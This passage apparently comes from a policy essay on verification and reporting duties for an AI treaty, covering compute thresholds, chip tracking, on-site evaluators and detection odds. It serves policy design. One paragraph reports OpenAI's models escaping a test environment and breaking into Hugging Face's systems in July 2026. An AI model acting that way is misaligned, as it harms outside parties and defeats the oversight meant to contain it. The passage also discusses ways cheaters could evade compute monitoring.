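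That advantage disappears if the government itself is cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for this case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that governments play a major role in AI development and that a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the checks.

Domestic law can supply the companies' half of the system. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks and gives government bodies powers to check those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could start with domestic rules and then expand them into international coordination. Foreign bribery rules developed in that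 order, although the convention came 20 years after the American law.

### Counts and descriptions

Drafters should ask AI developers for counts where they can, because a reported figure, such as 50,000 chips, can be shown to be wrong. No one can disprove a statement like "we test our models rigorously." Many torture reports rely on statements of that kind, whereas climate inventories give figures that others can check. Drafters should ask for descriptions only where there is a document or test result that an examiner could ask to see.

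Counting also has a weakness, since companies can relabel what they do. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define the work that makes AI more capable, so that a law or promise could limit the computing power spent on it. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then a company would gain nothing by moving its chips to safety research.

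*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a ledger built on such a definition. Each company would log every job its chips run, including who started it and which model and data it used. It would then publish the share of computing that went to each purpose. In one example, improving capabilities takes 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent and safety classifiers 4 percent. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it classed as harmless, chosen at random with probability proportional to their size.

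The random sample is a good idea. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing is really capabilities work, a sample of 30 will include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If the share is only 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent. A reader would still have to recognise from its description that the project was mislabelled.

Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to detect the change they have in mind, a cut in capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent of computing, but a small cut could easily go undetected.

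### A duty to declare runs above 10^26 operations

The simplest AI reporting duty would cover every training run that uses more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as multiplications. California's law, as passed, used this number to define a frontier model. Because each chip has a maximum speed, anyone who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most operations it could have run in a given period. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, so no company would exceed the threshold by accident.

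A duty to report only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed important models in 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could have declared none of those models and still complied fully. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training computing have usually been too high, so outsiders would not have known which models fell below the threshold.

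backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied there that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. "Most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. As an illustration, Nesov supposed that one of them took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, in which case a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it.

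Even on those figures, the threshold would not work for long. After one more threefold improvement, the same model would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations and nobody would have to declare it.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would cover more models but make checking harder. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 90 percent of them, 7.2 million are unaccounted for. That is about a tenth of what a 10^26 run needs, but just enough for a 10^25 run. Inspectors would have to account for a larger share of chip-hours at every site and visit many smaller sites.

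A threshold in a treaty should at least be easy to change. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could also let a technical body revise the threshold every year without ratification.

Another option is to measure the result of training instead of the computing that went into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers can't avoid such a limit by training more efficiently, because efficient methods lower the loss too. But Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own figures in response, points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the second stage, when models learn to write code and solve science problems. Outsiders would also need access to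 the model to check a reported loss.

### Other things that could trigger a report

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a threshold | Very large runs | Efficiently trained models | Chip numbers and records of their use |
| Result on a capability test | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities the test doesn't measure | Run the test again on the same model |
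| Data centre above a set size | The capacity to train and run models | What the chips are doing | Satellite images, power use, chip sales |
| Serious incident | Failures that have already happened | Near misses and harm nobody noticed | Accounts from victims |
| Use inside the company | Models the public has never seen | Models the company has trained but not yet used | Evaluators on site, employees |

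Capability tests come closest to measuring what people worry about. A developer could avoid the duty by testing badly or late, so the treaty would have to specify the tests and when to run them. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing as still in its early stages, and they also see a problem in confirming that the model tested is the one the company actually uses. Secure sections of a chip that run only code both sides have approved could help confirm this, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

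Data centres are the easiest item on the list to check, but declaring them provides the least information. As with a declared chemical factory, inspectors learn where to look but not what the site produces.

Whether an AI incident must be reported can depend on how the rule is worded, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered the incident, and OpenAI did tell the European regulator about it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

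OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch warn that the European rule may not cover future incidents either. A drafter could avoid much of this uncertainty by basing the definition of an incident on what the system did, such as leaving its test environment, instead of on how much damage followed. This would produce more reports of minor events, and examiners would need staff to sort them.

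Hugging Face could also have reported the break-in, so OpenAI would have had difficulty keeping it quiet. An escape that harmed nobody outside the company would have had no outside witness to report it.

Internal use matters because a company can use a powerful model for months, including to build the next one, before the public hears of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures a company could report: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three. Almost nobody outside a company can observe these things, so a duty to report them is worth little without people inside to check the reports.

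A workable duty would probably combine several triggers. Declarations of data centres would show inspectors where to look, and reports triggered by capability tests and internal use would identify which models to examine. Incident reports would show where the other reports had understated the risks.

### Chips, power lines and people

CFC-11 emissions could be detected because the gas escaped into air that anyone could sample. Training a model releases nothing so distinctive, but it does require chips, electricity and skilled staff.

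Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could record them at the factory and track them from there. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but manufacturers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

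Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. One way to check is for a data centre to log its work and let inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. This requires a computing centre that both sides trust with their secrets, and none exists. Another approach is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that they can serve customers but can't easily join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this limit needs only minor changes to existing technology. They warned in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, so drafters should check which ones are now ready.

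Satellite images and power data let governments check each other without permission. If a site draws 140 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site can run about 100,000 chips. Estimates of computing power are rougher, because a newer chip may do several times as much work with the same electricity. Governments can't tell from either figure whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

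The size of the world's chip stock also limits what any inventory can do. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The month-long run of 10^26 operations described above takes 100,000 H100s, or 0.5 percent of the stock. An inventory that missed 1 percent of the world's chips would therefore miss enough for two such runs a month, if one party held all the missing chips.

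People can report violations that images don't show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with detailed notes, protects whistleblowers who reveal secret chip stocks or banned research. The drafters reason that people working on a secret project may be afraid of what they are building. They consider letting states pay whistleblowers, but note that other governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect. The Soviet biologists who knew about the illegal whaling show that insiders can know a great deal but may have to wait a long time before they can speak. Protection therefore has to work while the violator is still in power, for instance by guaranteeing whistleblowers and their families a home abroad.

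The draft also provides for challenge inspections, and for governments to continue their own intelligence gathering as a backup. Because governments have been so reluctant to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI treaty should let its secretariat start one.

### Adding up the chances of detection

None of these sources needs to be reliable by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that chip records have a 0.2 chance of exposing a hidden training project, satellite and power data a 0.15 chance, and insiders a 0.3 chance. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them miss the project is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.48, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 0.52.

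In the earlier example of Ruritania's nerve gas, a government hiding something valuable was better off admitting it only if the chance of discovery exceeded 0.5. The three sources together raise the chance to just above 0.5. Without the insiders, it falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.85), or 0.32, and the government is again better off hiding what it has.

| Sources | Chance of detection | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
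| Chip records and satellite data | 0.32 | No |
| Those two and insiders, all independent | 0.52 | Yes |
| All three, but satellite analysts find only what chip records already show | 0.44 | No |

The last row shows what happens when sources miss the same sites. If analysts check satellite data only for sites that appear in the chip records, they will never find a site missing from those records. Satellite data then adds nothing, and the chance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.44. A drafter who counts three sources effectively has two. Letting one source guide another can still be worthwhile, because a tip from an employee may tell analysts where to look. But analysts should also use each source to search independently.

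The chance of discovery also depends on how long a secret has to last. If the chance is 0.32 in a single year, and each year is independent, it rises to 0.54 over two years. Inspectors have decades to find nerve gas in a bunker, but a training run may be over in three months, and discovering it afterwards doesn't undo it.

All these numbers are guesses, and so are the gains and losses behind the 0.5 threshold. It would take a far higher chance of discovery to deter a government that thinks a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting behaviour. Here, protecting insiders raises the chance of discovery by 20 percentage points, while adding satellite data to the other two sources raises it by only 8.

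### Evaluators in the building

The examiners could be officials of other governments (as at the OECD), independent experts (as on the torture committee), or inspectors with rights of entry (like the OPCW's). AI companies and American legislators have recently shown the most interest in a fourth option, having outside evaluators work inside the company. The closest precedent is the OPCW inspectors who stayed at chemical weapons destruction plants.

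Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this as one of five principles for legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

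The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require AI companies to have government evaluators on site, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The representatives published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act are similar proposals, and none of the three is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

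Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that anyone else learns what they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the group extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what important evidence was missing.

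This is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary assessment, and it resembles managed access at a military base. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving examiners the right to send an unredacted version to a small secretariat, while the public gets the conclusions and a list of what the company withheld.

Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views or hope for a job there. Rotating them and paying them from a common fund would help, though evaluators who rotate would know less about each company's systems.

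An American evaluator in an American company can reassure Americans, but reassuring a rival government is harder. A Chinese official has little reason to believe the evaluator's report, since the evaluator works for the American government. For a treaty, governments would have to admit some foreign or international staff, or accept technical checks that don't depend on trusting the other side's officials. None of the American bills was written to support a treaty, though a company that already has a desk and a security procedure for evaluators could more easily admit another one.

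### After a bad report

A treaty should treat a late report, a truthful report of a failure and a false report differently, though all three look bad. For late or incomplete reports, a good model is the brief suspension of Greece's emissions trading rights. An AI treaty could suspend a party's access to other members' safety test results, or its companies' right to bid for certain government contracts, until the party submits the missing report.

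A company that promptly admits a failure should face much milder consequences than one that hides it, or companies will have no reason to come forward. A regulator can still demand repairs and a second test before the company uses the model again.

To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen recommend using a channel that already carries penalties for misreporting. Companies could first include the figures in the frameworks they publish under SB 53 and later move them into their financial disclosures, where a false statement can have serious legal consequences. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully, which would also catch honest errors. Both acknowledge that executives could still lie, or that employees could deceive them.

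Penalties on states are harder to design because states can leave the treaty. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it faced a large penalty, and an AI treaty without the United States or China would have little point. Drafters can place the heaviest penalties on companies, through national law, and keep those on states light. The strongest sanction against a state that cheats may then be that its rivals stop complying too. AI resembles arms control more than human rights here, because other governments have a strong reason to react. But the threat is crude, because carrying it out ends the restraint the treaty was meant to secure.

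### Keeping up with new models

Parties to the torture convention report every four years and parties to the Paris Agreement every two. Developers now release models weeks apart, so even a yearly report would describe systems that the company had already replaced. The world's AI computing capacity also grew an estimated 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a complete list of the world's AI chips would cover less than 40 percent of capacity 12 months later.

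How soon and how often a company reports should depend on what it is reporting. Companies should report serious incidents within days, as under the EU's code of practice. They should report a new model before they start relying on it internally, because a report made only at public release may miss the months when the model does the most to build its successor. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing figures on computing use every two weeks. Policies change slowly enough that companies can describe them once a year.

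Frequent reports are useless if nobody reads them, and the torture committee can't keep up with 11 a year. Ten developers filing every two weeks would produce 260 a year. Software could check every report for inconsistencies, and examiners could review a random tenth in depth. A developer that filed 26 reports a year would then have about a 94 percent chance of getting at least one in-depth review, without knowing in advance which report would be chosen. Companies would bear most of the cost, but one that already logs its computing for billing and planning should be able to produce the figures fairly cheaply.

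### Where the treaty comparison breaks down

AI is easier to monitor than many things that treaties cover. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, compared with the thousands of firms that might bribe foreign officials or the nearly 5,000 plants that the OPCW can inspect. Their largest data centres show up in satellite images and take a long time to build, and the chips inside come from a short supply chain.

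These advantages apply mainly to frontier companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, so watching a few laboratories would leave most of the world's capacity unobserved. If models keep getting cheaper to train, more of that capacity will matter.

Software is also much easier to copy than a weapon. OPCW inspectors can watch a shell go into an incinerator and know it no longer exists. A developer can delete a model in front of an inspector and keep a copy on drives that fit in a suitcase. A declaration that a state has destroyed a dangerous model would therefore be almost impossible to verify, so a treaty would do better to control the chips needed to run such models. Inspectors also know what sarin is, but experts still disagree about which test results make a model dangerous.

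Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to AI reporting than to climate or human rights reporting because the secrets are worth so much. Anthropic's redactions suggest that a page of training methods could save a rival months of work. Under managed access, a site can hide a missile's guidance equipment while chemical inspectors look for nerve gas, but the file that shows an AI company's compliance may itself be the trade secret.

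Rivalry could also produce the kind of leakage that researchers found in foreign bribery, with developers outside the agreement speeding up as those inside slow down. Lifland and colleagues argue that the effect could run the other way, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either. Which one is larger matters a great deal to a drafter deciding whether to begin with a few willing countries, because AI developers constantly learn from their competitors, whereas the bribery convention shifted some business to outsiders without teaching them anything.
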